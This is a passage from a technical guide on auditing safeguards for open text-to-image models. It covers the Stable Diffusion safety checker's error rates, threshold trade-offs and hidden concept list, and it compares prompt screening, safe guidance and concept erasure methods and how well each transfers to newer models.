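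The best evidence for an overall false-positive rate comes from ordinary photographs. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran the safety checker on three collections of photographs. They assumed all the photographs were harmless, so they counted every flag as a mistake.

| Photographs | Number | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
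| PASS (no people) | 11,685 | 131 | 1.1% | 0.9–1.3% |
| MSCOCO (people) | 11,628 | 144 | 1.2% | 1.1–1.5% |
| GCC (people) | 11,106 | 520 | 4.7% | 4.3–5.1% |

The rate for GCC is almost four times that for MSCOCO, far more than sampling error could produce. GCC's makers collected its pictures from the web with looser rules, and more of them probably look like nudity. An operator who wants to know how often the filter will annoy customers has to measure it on pictures like the ones they make. Friedrich and colleagues found a rate of 1.18% on 1.5 million real web photographs, which is close to the two lower rates, although some of the flagged photographs may really have been explicit.

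Leu and colleagues also found that sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts were among the parts of the pictures that raised the scores. Two other classifiers in the study passed the pictures that showed only food, so the filter's mistake seems to come from comparing whole pictures with a short list of concepts.

The checker's errors affected some groups of people more than others. In GCC, it flagged 5.5% of pictures of women and 4.1% of pictures of men, but in MSCOCO the two rates were nearly equal. In both collections, it flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin (5.2% against 1.6% in GCC), though the GCC figure for darker skin comes from only 17 flagged pictures.

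Age made a larger difference than gender. The checker flagged 9.1% of GCC's pictures of children, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64. Leu and colleagues say the cause is unclear and note that many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. The special-care rule is another likely cause, because it applies stricter thresholds to these pictures. An auditor could find out how much it contributes by saving the similarities and recalculating the scores with $a$ fixed at 0.

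Such differences persist in newer moderation models. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared similarity-based filters with vision-language models on annotated GCC pictures. Two of the systems were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. The vision-language models at least gave written reasons, which an auditor can compare with the policy.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how the checker is used. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) rejected it as a judge because of its many false positives but considered it suitable for warning users and withholding pictures. This distinction is reasonable. If a safeguard reduces nudity from 5% of pictures to 1%, a judge that wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless pictures will hide much of the improvement. A user who gets an unnecessary black square, however, can try another seed.

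A low rate of wrong blocks doesn't necessarily mean a filter is good, either. A filter that ignores most kinds of harm could easily match the checker's near-zero refusal rate in OVERT.

### Measuring missed pictures

Harmful pictures that the filter misses are harder to study because someone has to collect harmful pictures first. Leu and colleagues did not study them, citing a lack of reliable datasets and the ethics of downloading and keeping such material. Rando and colleagues showed examples of misses but did not estimate recall on a representative set. They found that some misses occur because CLIP reduces the whole picture to a single vector, so a small sensitive element in a busy picture has little effect on the score. They suggested checking parts of the picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

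The published scores mix different kinds of failure. Qu and colleagues' F1 of 0.727 for sexual content in generated pictures combines missed unsafe pictures with wrongly blocked safe ones. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, and the checker agreed with their final labels on 59.0%. The best alternative, OpenAI's moderation tool, agreed on 89.2%. The confidence interval for the checker is 54% to 64%, so sampling error doesn't explain its poor result.

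Leng and colleagues counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as unsafe, as well as sexual ones. The checker was bound to miss many of the non-sexual ones, and the 59.0% agreement rate lumps those misses together with nudity it should have caught. The rate is a good reason not to use the checker as a general safety judge, but it is weak evidence of how well the checker detects nudity.

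An audit can avoid this problem by reporting recall separately for each category of the policy. Low recall on sexual content would suggest poor detection, while low recall on gore would confirm the coverage gap, which a different threshold wouldn't fix. If the true recall is around 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 harmful pictures from different prompts, and more if several come from the same prompt.

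### Varying the threshold

A filter's threshold is a choice about which errors to accept, so an audit at one setting describes only one of the filters that an operator could run. Suppose an auditor has 200 sexual pictures and 1,000 harmless ones, all labelled by people, and adds the same small number to every score:

| Added to every score | Sexual pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
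| −0.01 | 118 of 200 (59%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 0 | 146 of 200 (73%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
| +0.01 | 168 of 200 (84%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |
| +0.02 | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

If 1% of a service's pictures are sexual, moving from 0 to +0.01 catches 11 more sexual pictures in every 10,000 pictures and wrongly blocks about 337 more harmless ones, or 31 for each extra catch. The next step wrongly blocks about 120 for each extra catch. The operator may decide to take only the first step.

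Raising the starting value of the adjustment is the obvious way to run this test in the public code, but it doesn't work. According to a comment in the code, a higher value makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless pictures. However, a special-care match replaces the starting value with 0.01 instead of adding to it. If the starting value were 0.03, pictures that resemble children would get an adjustment of only 0.01, so the filter would be more lenient with them than with most other pictures.

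In the ONNX version, the starting value affects only the special-care scores. Raising it triggers the rule more often, but no concept's score can rise by more than 0.01. It is safer to save the 20 raw similarities for each picture, before any rounding, and calculate the scores separately for each setting. This requires a small change to the code, because it normally returns a yes or no for each picture and discards the scores.

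Saved similarities also let the auditor adjust the threshold for one concept at a time. In the paper's examples of blocked swimsuit pictures, every picture exceeded the threshold for the same concept, and some also exceeded the thresholds for two others. Raising only the shared concept's threshold would release just the pictures that exceeded no other. The auditor would then have to check how many explicit pictures had exceeded that threshold alone.

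### The dispute over the hidden concepts

The developers gave two reasons for withholding the list. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's contribution to the model card for version 1.4, states that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

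One commenter on natolambert's change asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, since some people would want to be sure of its protection and others would want to know if it hid too much. The thread shows no answer. According to the later audit, the filter detected only sexual content.

Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users explicit words was a valid reason to hide the filter's list, but thought that hiding it did more harm than good. Developers who built products on Stable Diffusion couldn't assess the filter's risks or know that they needed another filter for violence. Outsiders couldn't help repair the filter, and a hidden list could conceal censorship. The researchers cited an old computer security principle that a system's protection should not depend on keeping its design secret.

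The auditors have the better argument. A sentence like "this filter detects only sexual content" would have given developers the most important fact without exposing anyone to an explicit word, and the full list could have gone behind a warning. Secrecy did little to protect the filter because anyone running the model on their own computer can leave it out. Secrecy might have helped hosted services that used the same filter, but only until October 2022. After publishing, the auditors learned that LAION already had a plain list of the concepts in an obscure public repository. That list had five special-care concepts, two more than the checker has, and the difference remains unexplained.

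Official documentation is still thin. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes the filter as a tool for identifying "NSFW" ("not safe for work") images, a term that usually means sexual content but can include violence. The card doesn't list the filter's concepts, thresholds or error rates. Under training data, testing data, metrics and results, it has only "More information needed". It also warns against using the filter with Hugging Face's Transformers library, but its example loads the filter from that library.

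The version 1.4 model card is more informative, but it describes the filter as comparing "class probability", whereas the code calculates cosine similarities, not probabilities. For now, anyone who wants to understand the filter has to read both the code and the 2022 audit. Even specialists can miss the audit. Leu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the details of the 17 concepts had not been revealed.

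On *Stable Safety*, a page about its safety commitments, Stability AI praises open models for letting researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Outsiders did find faults in the safety checker, which supports this claim, but they had to spend time discovering what the developers could have documented.

### Reporting to the maintainers

Rando and colleagues sent their findings to both the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had built the model into Hugging Face's software. Notifying both was sensible because different people may maintain the stored concepts and the code around them. The recipients acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. Friedrich and colleagues also gave model providers their results before publication so the providers could review them and make changes.

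A useful report includes the full record of the run and lists coverage gaps separately from detection errors, because a missing concept and a badly chosen threshold need different fixes. It can include unaltered copies of harmless pictures that the filter wrongly blocked. For harmful pictures that the filter missed, the scores and a description of the category are often enough, and the maintainers can ask for more through a private channel.

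Rando and colleagues also wanted developers to name a contact for such reports and keep a public, regularly updated list of known failures. They criticised the timing of Stable Diffusion's launch. Stability AI gave researchers access 12 days before the public release, but that early version had no safety filter until three days before the release, which left outsiders little time to test the filter.

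If the maintainers change the filter, the auditor should rerun it on the saved pictures to see whether the reported failures are fixed, and on new ones to see whether the fix works beyond those cases. The file history in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the original weights, a model card added later and a conversion to another file format, but no revised set of concepts.

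## Testing prompt screening and safeguards inside the model

Without its safety checker, Stable Diffusion attempts whatever the prompt describes. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face and the five most downloaded on Civitai. They wrote 50 prompts for nudity, sexual acts, violence and compromising pictures of public figures, ran each with 20 seeds, and generated 24,000 images in total. They found no refusal behaviour in any of the ten models.

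A moderation service from the company Hive rated an average of 35.5% of the images safe. The share ranged from 18.4% for Epic Realism, a retrained model from Civitai, to 55.1% for Stable Diffusion 3. The models did not refuse any of the requests that led to safe images, but they sometimes failed to draw what was requested. For example, they cropped 54% of their pictures of nude men at the waist, and most of their celebrities were unrecognisable or unrealistic. A more capable model could produce fewer safe images from the same requests.

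Stable Diffusion's generation loop has no step that can decline a request. The U-Net predicts noise and the scheduler subtracts it to produce a picture. A test of refusal therefore needs an added component that accepts or rejects requests, and the results describe that component. Safeguards that alter the generation process don't refuse requests either, so testers have to count the harmful pictures produced with those safeguards in place.

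### Screening the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. A text classifier, trained on labelled prompts, can also consider the rest of the prompt. Other filters read the output of the model's own text encoder, which is what the U-Net receives. *Latent Guard* checks that output against a list of harmful concepts, matching meanings instead of spellings.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a recogniser of this kind for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The text encoder puts a marker at the end of every prompt. They found that this marker draws more on the rest of the prompt than any other token does, so its embedding summarises the prompt. When they plotted these embeddings, harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters.

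SafeGuider's recogniser is a three-layer network that takes the 768 numbers of the marker's embedding and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. It was trained on about 80% of a collection of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 harmful prompts. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the U-Net unchanged. For any other prompt, a second step searches for words to drop, aiming for a safety score of 0.8 while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. SafeGuider therefore returns a picture even for a flagged prompt, so to test refusal, a tester can run the recogniser alone and block whatever it flags.

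The recogniser missed 5.5% of I2P's sexual prompts and 1.4% of the others, and wrongly flagged 0.15% of a set of MSCOCO captions. An open text classifier missed 25% of the sexual prompts and wrongly flagged 35% of the captions. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 1% of the captions but missed 91% of the sexual prompts.

These figures probably flatter SafeGuider. They count every I2P prompt as harmful, so some of OpenAI's "misses" may be correct decisions about innocent prompts.

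The two kinds of test prompt also differ in style. MSCOCO captions plainly describe photographs, while I2P prompts often name artists and art websites. A recogniser could score well partly by telling these styles apart. Some of the harmless training captions contained alarming words, such as one about a medical exercise on gunshot wounds, so the recogniser was trained on some borderline wording. Testing it on a few hundred harmless prompts from Lexica, I2P's source, would show how much style affects its score.

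With its rewriting step, SafeGuider reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found by 83% on the sexual I2P prompts. The recogniser had flagged 94.5% of those prompts, so some rewritten ones probably still produced nudity. On harmless captions, the CLIP score (the average similarity between prompt and picture, multiplied by 100) was 28.41 with and without the safeguard. The whole system added about 12 seconds to a 65-second generation. A model with a different text encoder may need a new recogniser, and Qi and colleagues trained one for the T5 encoder in FLUX.1.

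### Steering each denoising step

Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the guidance formula. At each step the U-Net makes a third prediction, from a text that lists unwanted content such as hate, violence and nudity. Schramowski adds a safety term, $\gamma$, to ordinary guidance:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

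The difference $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ pulls the picture towards the prompt, as before. The difference $\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ is the direction of the unwanted content, and subtracting it pushes the picture the other way. The factor $\mu$ decides how hard to push, separately for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\ |s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{unsafe}})|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

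The threshold $\lambda$ controls how many numbers the safeguard changes, and the scale $s$ controls how quickly the push reaches full strength. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap at 1.)

In the earlier guidance example, the empty prediction was 0.2, the prompted one was 0.3 and the result was 0.95. Suppose the unsafe prediction is 0.35, with $\lambda$ = 0.01 and $s$ = 1,000. The prompted prediction minus the unsafe one is −0.05, which is below the threshold, so $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.15. The result is then 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.175. If the unsafe prediction were 0.25, the difference would be +0.05, $\mu$ would be 0, and the result would stay at 0.95.

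The method has two further controls, a warm-up period and momentum. During the warm-up, the software doesn't apply the safety term, so that the composition can form first. Momentum adds a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens the correction wherever its direction stays the same.

Schramowski tested four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating ten pictures for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, and counted a picture as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The last column gives the FID on harmless MSCOCO captions. FID measures the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real photographs, so lower is better.

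| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s$ | $\lambda$ | Harmful pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

Schramowski reports that the judges had a false positive rate of about 9%. Many of the images they still flagged at the Max setting may therefore be errors, and this test couldn't distinguish Max from a perfect safeguard.

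FID got steadily worse, but the match between harmless captions and pictures hardly changed. In a user study, about 63% of answers rated the safeguarded picture as good as or better than the original. Schramowski reads this as a slight preference for the safeguard, but the 63% includes ties. If a quarter of the answers were ties, two indistinguishable sets of pictures would also score about 63%.

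### Changing the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) makes a similar push permanent by training it into the U-Net. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) keep one copy of the model frozen while they train another. The training needs only a short text naming the concept to erase, such as "nudity", and no new pictures.

At each training step, the copy under training produces a partly denoised latent for that text. The frozen copy predicts the noise in it twice, once with the text and once without. The difference between its predictions is the direction of the concept, and the training target lies on the opposite side of the empty prediction. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the objective out as a squared error:

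$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{trained}} - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2\,\right], \qquad \epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{trained}}$ is the prediction for the concept from the copy being trained, $\epsilon_{\text{concept}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ are the frozen copy's predictions for the concept and for an empty prompt, and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without the concept and 0.3 with it, the target at $\eta$ = 1 is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. After training, a prompt for the concept steers the picture away from it. If the guidance scale is 7.5 and the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.2, the result would be 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 from the original model.

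The choice of which layers to train matters as much as the strength of the erasure. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and suits erasing a named artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

In the main test, Gandikota and colleagues generated one picture per I2P prompt and used NudeNet to detect exposed body parts. NudeNet found them in 796 pictures (16.9%) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 134 (2.8%) after 1,000 training steps with ESD-u at $\eta$ = 1.

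Strengthening the erasure from $\eta$ = 1 to $\eta$ = 10 raised the reduction in nudity only from 83% to 92%, while the loss in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. A tester who looked only at the usual quality scores, FID and CLIP, would have missed this damage. At $\eta$ = 1, FID on MSCOCO captions improved from 14.50 to 13.68, and the CLIP score hardly changed. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID improved because MSCOCO contains no nudity.

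Erasing harmless objects shows the side effects more clearly. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one object erased. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the objects in 78.2% of pictures on average. Afterwards, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% and the nine other objects in 63.2%. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but reduced recognition of the other objects the most. Erasing churches mostly failed because the model removed the crosses but still drew the buildings.

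Later papers describe other faults in ESD. According to *All but One* (2023), it tends to replace the erased subject with something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. *CRCE* (2025) notes that ESD's objective covers only the target and ignores both related and unrelated subjects. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that a high learning rate spoiled text in pictures, and that the original ESD method doesn't carry over to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different kind of scheduler.

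### How filtering the training data compares

Both methods work on a model that has already been trained. Filtering the training data, as Stability AI did for versions 2.0 and 2.1, requires training again, which takes far more compute than 1,000 steps of editing. The filtering also can't be adjusted after training, while an operator can change Safe Latent Diffusion's strength for each request.

In Gandikota and colleagues' test, version 2.0 produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, about half as many as version 1.4 but three times as many as the erased model. Filtering seems to reduce fidelity to the prompt very little, however. On harmless captions, Zhang and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 24.53 for version 2.1 and 24.56 for version 1.4, compared with 23.97 for ESD and 23.03 for Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting. The change of text encoder may again have affected the results.

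Schramowski found that combining filtering with safety guidance reduced nudity more than either did alone. The guidance relies on the model's knowledge of what to avoid, so Schramowski advises against removing all such material from the training data. Someone who wants the model to be unable to draw the content would disagree.

### Two designs from 2026

Disciplined Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues' system, scores the prompt and edits the picture if the score indicates danger. A small network adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding, and the system finds the 11 nearest harmful prompts and the 11 nearest harmless ones in its stored set. It scores the new prompt by its closeness to the two groups. If the score indicates danger, the system generates a provisional picture, adds noise to one patch of its latent at a time, and measures how much each change reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful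 prompts. It then blurs the regions where noise reduced that similarity most.

On I2P's 931 sexual prompts, NudeNet found 96.7% fewer exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the safeguard than in images from the same model without it. On harmless captions, the CLIP score was 24.45 with the safeguard, close to the original 24.56.

But in a separate experiment with Stable Diffusion's safety checker as the judge, Zhang and colleagues still found harmful output for 14% of the I2P prompts and up to 20% in the other sets at the recommended setting. Blurring can hide a body part from a detector that looks for outlines, but a filter that compares the whole picture with sexual concepts may still flag the image. Only human labels could show which judge is more accurate.

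The paper has inconsistencies that anyone repeating the work should resolve first. The full system scores 99.5% on one prompt set in the main results but 92.8% on the same set in a later comparison of its parts. Under the stated rule, a higher threshold should flag more prompts, but in the results it flags fewer. The paper also describes repaired pictures with newly clothed figures, which blurring can't produce.

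The paper's other measure of harm to ordinary pictures is LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two pictures. The paper describes it as a comparison with the original model's output, which should give the original model a score of 0. But the original model scores 0.78, the same as the safeguarded model, so the pictures must have been compared with something else, probably real photographs. A generated picture differs so much from a photograph of a similar scene that this score could easily miss moderate damage.

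*InGuard* tests its three-stage safeguard, described in the first section, on five newer open models but not on Stable Diffusion. It uses 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model wrote by describing real images, including harmless prompts close to the forbidden categories. Another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, checked the generated pictures for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The safeguard reduced the share of requests that produced a harmful picture from between 43% and 56%, depending on the model, to between 1.2% and 2.1%.

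These figures count a blocked request as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score perfectly. The paper also reports how often a harmless request was blocked or produced a picture that no longer matched the prompt. This happened in 2.6% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of filters, one before generation and one after.

This measure leaves out prompts labeled risky that produce a harmless picture. The prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests whose original picture was safe. Many of those users would still get an image, but possibly an altered one, and an over-refusal test should count these requests.

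Most of the protection also seems to come from blocking, since the stage that edits the prompt's embeddings turned only 30% to 68% of the harmful pictures it handled into safe ones. Qwen3.7-Plus supplied labels for both training and the final test, so the system may have learned Qwen's mistakes. In a manual check of about 1,000 labelled images, more than 98% of the labels were correct, which limits this problem for clear cases.

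### When two tests give opposite rankings

Studies by Qi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P's sexual prompts. Both used NudeNet to measure the reduction in exposed body parts, but their results differ widely. Both tested SafeGen, which edits the U-Net's self-attention layers to suppress explicit images regardless of the prompt.

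| | Reduction in Qi and colleagues' test | Reduction in Zhang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| ESD | 81.0% | 63.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| SafeGen | 58.6% | 92.7% |
| The researchers' own system | 83.3% | 96.7% |

ESD does better than Safe Latent Diffusion in one test and worse in the other, and SafeGen moves from last place to second. NudeNet's labels and threshold, the variant of ESD, or the seeds could contribute to these differences. In both tests, the researchers' own system ranks first. Combining figures from different papers could produce almost any order, so a tester who wants to rank safeguards should rerun all of them in the same setup.

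### Removal and suppression

A safeguard may remove a subject, so that the model can no longer draw it, or suppress it, so that the model keeps the ability but the tested prompts no longer bring it out. Safe Latent Diffusion only suppresses subjects, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. ESD does change the weights, but if the model rarely draws the subject from the original prompts, the subject could have been either removed or suppressed.

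Generating more pictures can't prove that an erased model has lost the ability to depict a subject, although one clear picture of the subject proves that the ability remains. If the model produces no nudity in 1,000 independent pictures, the Wilson interval still extends to a rate of 0.4% on prompts of that kind, and the result doesn't apply to other kinds.

The tester can still get better evidence than a single total by reporting separate rates for prompts that name the subject and prompts that only describe it, as in the earlier church example. Partial depictions also help show what the model has lost. If it draws churches without crosses, it has lost a detail but kept the concept of a church.

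A model trained on filtered data is an imperfect standard for real removal, though it seems a natural one. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity, and even Friedrich and colleagues' model trained on clean data produced some unsafe pictures.

Erased content has often proved recoverable, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that most erasure methods are designed with little attention to whether the erasure lasts. Gandikota and colleagues overstated their result in 2023 when they claimed that their method removed concepts permanently, even for people with access to the weights.

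The rest of their case for erasure is stronger. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion can switch off a separate filter in seconds, but erasure changes the weights themselves, so the safeguard remains when the model is shared. The edit needs no new data and takes much less compute than retraining. It also helps people who never wanted the content, since ESD removed most of the nudity from images generated with I2P's real user prompts.

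That is a substantial benefit for ordinary use, even if the safeguard isn't permanent. The test should match the developer's claim. A developer who promises fewer unwanted surprises needs to show a low rate of unwanted images on both ordinary and risky-looking prompts, with little damage to harmless pictures. These tests don't support the much stronger claim that the weights are safe to publish because the model can't draw something.

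### Symptoms and likely faults

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless subjects vanish or lose parts, such as castles without towers | The erasure is too strong, or the subjects share features with the target | Test neighbouring subjects one by one, then lower $\eta$ |
| People look distorted in ordinary portraits | Erasing nudity has damaged features such as skin that all pictures of people need | Compare paired portraits with the safeguard on and off |
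| The erased subject turns into something unrelated | The training objective pushes away from the target without setting a replacement | Look at the pictures as well as the score |
| The subject disappears when named but not when described | The safeguard acts on the word, as ESD-x does by design | Report named and described prompts separately |
| Only one judge sees the score fall | The safeguard hides what that judge detects, or the other judge makes false positives | Have people label pictures on which the judges disagree |
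| Few pictures are harmful, but many are unrecognisable | The safeguard ruins pictures instead of making them safe | Count recognisable subjects among the "safe" pictures |
| FID and CLIP score hold steady while users complain | Averages hide damage to particular subjects | Measure accuracy subject by subject |
| A prompt filter passes photo captions but blocks many ordinary users | It has learned a style of writing | Take harmless and harmful test prompts from the same source |
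| Lettering in pictures becomes garbled | The learning rate was too high during erasure | Compare signs and labels before and after, then retrain at a lower rate |
| Pictures are identical with the safeguard on and off | The safeguard never ran, or its warm-up lasts longer than the whole generation | Log the size of the correction at each step |

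## Checking whether a result holds on other open models

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Transfer, the degree to which a result found on one system holds on another, is best measured first on other open models, because a tester can still switch the safeguard off and see the pictures it would have prevented. If a result disappears on Stable Diffusion XL, the tester has no basis for extending it to a commercial service.

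### What changed after version 1.4

Later Stable Diffusion models replaced version 1.4's single CLIP text encoder with a larger one or with several, and FLUX.1 combines the same CLIP encoder with T5-XXL. Some open models use a general-purpose language model instead of CLIP. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, list Qwen2.5-VL as the encoder of Qwen-Image and Qwen3 as the encoder of Z-Image-Turbo.

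The network that removes the noise has changed too. A U-Net takes in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, while a diffusion transformer, such as FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5, passes the words and the latent patches through the same stack of layers, where they mix.

A third group of generators uses a multimodal language model, which handles text and pictures in one network. Some, including Janus and VILA-U, predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, and do not remove noise.

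| Safeguard | Part it depends on | What happens on a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or text classifier | The wording of the prompt | It still runs, but the model may understand prompts that version 1.4 couldn't |
| Recogniser that reads the encoder's output, such as SafeGuider's | The text encoder | It needs retraining, as it did for FLUX.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Noise predictions for several texts | It can run on a diffusion transformer, but not on a model that predicts no noise |
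| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Someone has to choose other layers if the model has none |
| Safety checker | The finished picture | It still runs, but its error rates may change |

### Baseline rates and older safeguards

A transformer backbone doesn't by itself make a model safer or less safe. When Xue and colleagues ran I2P without safeguards, 42.6% of the pictures from PixArt-XL and 41.7% of those from Qwen-Image, also diffusion transformers, were flagged. Those rates are close to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's 45.7% but well above FLUX.1 Dev's 24.7%. They are also close to the 39% that Schramowski found for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same pair of judges. Poppi and colleagues used that pair too and found similar rates for the two models both groups tested, 38.4% for Qwen-Image and 28.6% for FLUX.1 Dev.

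FLUX.1's lower rate may partly reflect the settings. One list in Xue and colleagues' appendix gives the picture size as 256 by 256 pixels for FLUX.1 and 512 by 512 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers also warn that a rate can be low because the classifiers miss harmful content. On another prompt set, the classifiers flagged only 2.9% of FLUX.1's pictures about economic harm, a subject that neither was designed to recognise.

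The researchers then adapted several older safeguards to two of the transformers. One of these safeguards, SAFREE, edits the prompt's embeddings to remove whatever lies in a stored "toxic" region. The researchers' own system, SafeDIG, learns how the model's internal activity differs between matched safe and harmful prompts, then pushes that activity towards the safe side. The table gives the share of I2P pictures that the classifiers flagged.

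| | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 24.7% | 45.7% |
| SAFREE | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| ESD | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% | 25.7% |

SAFREE made FLUX.1 worse, and ESD barely changed it. The researchers adapted these competing methods themselves, so the poor results could be due to the adaptations rather than the methods. They also left sexual content out of ESD's training material to see whether protection would spread to a new category, so the figures aren't comparable with ESD's 83% reduction in nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

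The best place to intervene in a transformer isn't obvious either. In a separate experiment on FLUX.1, steering the text encoder lowered the flagged share from 24.7% to 20.5%, and steering a middle block, where words and picture first mix, lowered it to 18.9%. Steering a block near the output barely changed the share, at 24.4%, and disturbed the pictures most, with an FID of 11.9, compared with 6.4 for the middle block and 1.4 for the text encoder.

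### PromptSafe and the shared encoder

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *PromptSafe* what happens when a safeguard trained with one text encoder is moved to a model that uses another. PromptSafe puts a "soft prompt" before the user's prompt. A soft prompt is a trained vector that sits where a word's embedding would but doesn't correspond to any actual word.

To train it, the researchers collected 572 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a safe prompt about the same scene. They adjusted the vector until the U-Net's noise prediction for a harmful prompt, with the vector in front, resembled its prediction for the safe rewrite. A small classifier then scales the vector for each new prompt:

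$$v' = \gamma\, v^*$$

Here $v^*$ is the trained vector and $\gamma$ is the classifier's estimate of how harmful the prompt is, from 0 to 1. In one test, $\gamma$ averaged 0.99 for harmful prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones, so harmless prompts received very little of the correction.

On version 1.4, PromptSafe lowered the average share of unsafe pictures across four categories from 38.2% to 2.4%, while the CLIP score on harmless captions fell only from 26.56 to 26.30. The researchers identified unsafe pictures with MultiHeaded, the classifier described earlier. They had also used it to select their training pairs, so the 2.4% may be too low.

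Jing and colleagues also used the vectors from one model on others without retraining. The vectors remained effective between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which share a text encoder. They were less effective on version 2 and XL, which the researchers attribute to incompatible embeddings. Sexual content still fell by over 18% on XL, compared with 97% on version 1.4, where it fell from 72.6% to 2.0%.

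This is consistent with the safeguard depending on the encoder, but it doesn't show that the encoder is the cause. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 also share a U-Net design and training data, so almost any safeguard should carry over between them.

When the researchers trained new vectors for versions 2 and 2.1, the protection was strong again. The training method therefore transferred to those models, even though the vectors already trained did not. This difference can easily be unclear in a paper, and it matters to anyone who hopes to download a safeguard and attach it to another model.

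### CALM: does all harmful content have something in common?

SAFREE treats harmful content as a single region of the encoder's space. Park and colleagues tested this assumption with 30 phrases for each of I2P's seven categories, which include hate, nudity and self-harm. They found the main directions along which each category's phrases varied, then measured how far the directions of different categories overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average overlap was 0.028, only slightly more than the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories such as animals, food and furniture, and less than the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds.

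They also built a combined harmful region from six categories and tested it on the seventh. It covered the seventh much less well than the other six, and adding more directions didn't close the gap.

A larger region also includes harmless phrases that are close in meaning to harmful ones. A simple classifier caught 94.5% of new harmful phrases and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones, but it also flagged 27% of allowed phrases on related subjects such as boxing, surgery and war memorials. The researchers found the same general pattern with T5 and with Stable Diffusion XL's larger OpenCLIP encoder, so the problem isn't limited to version 1.4.

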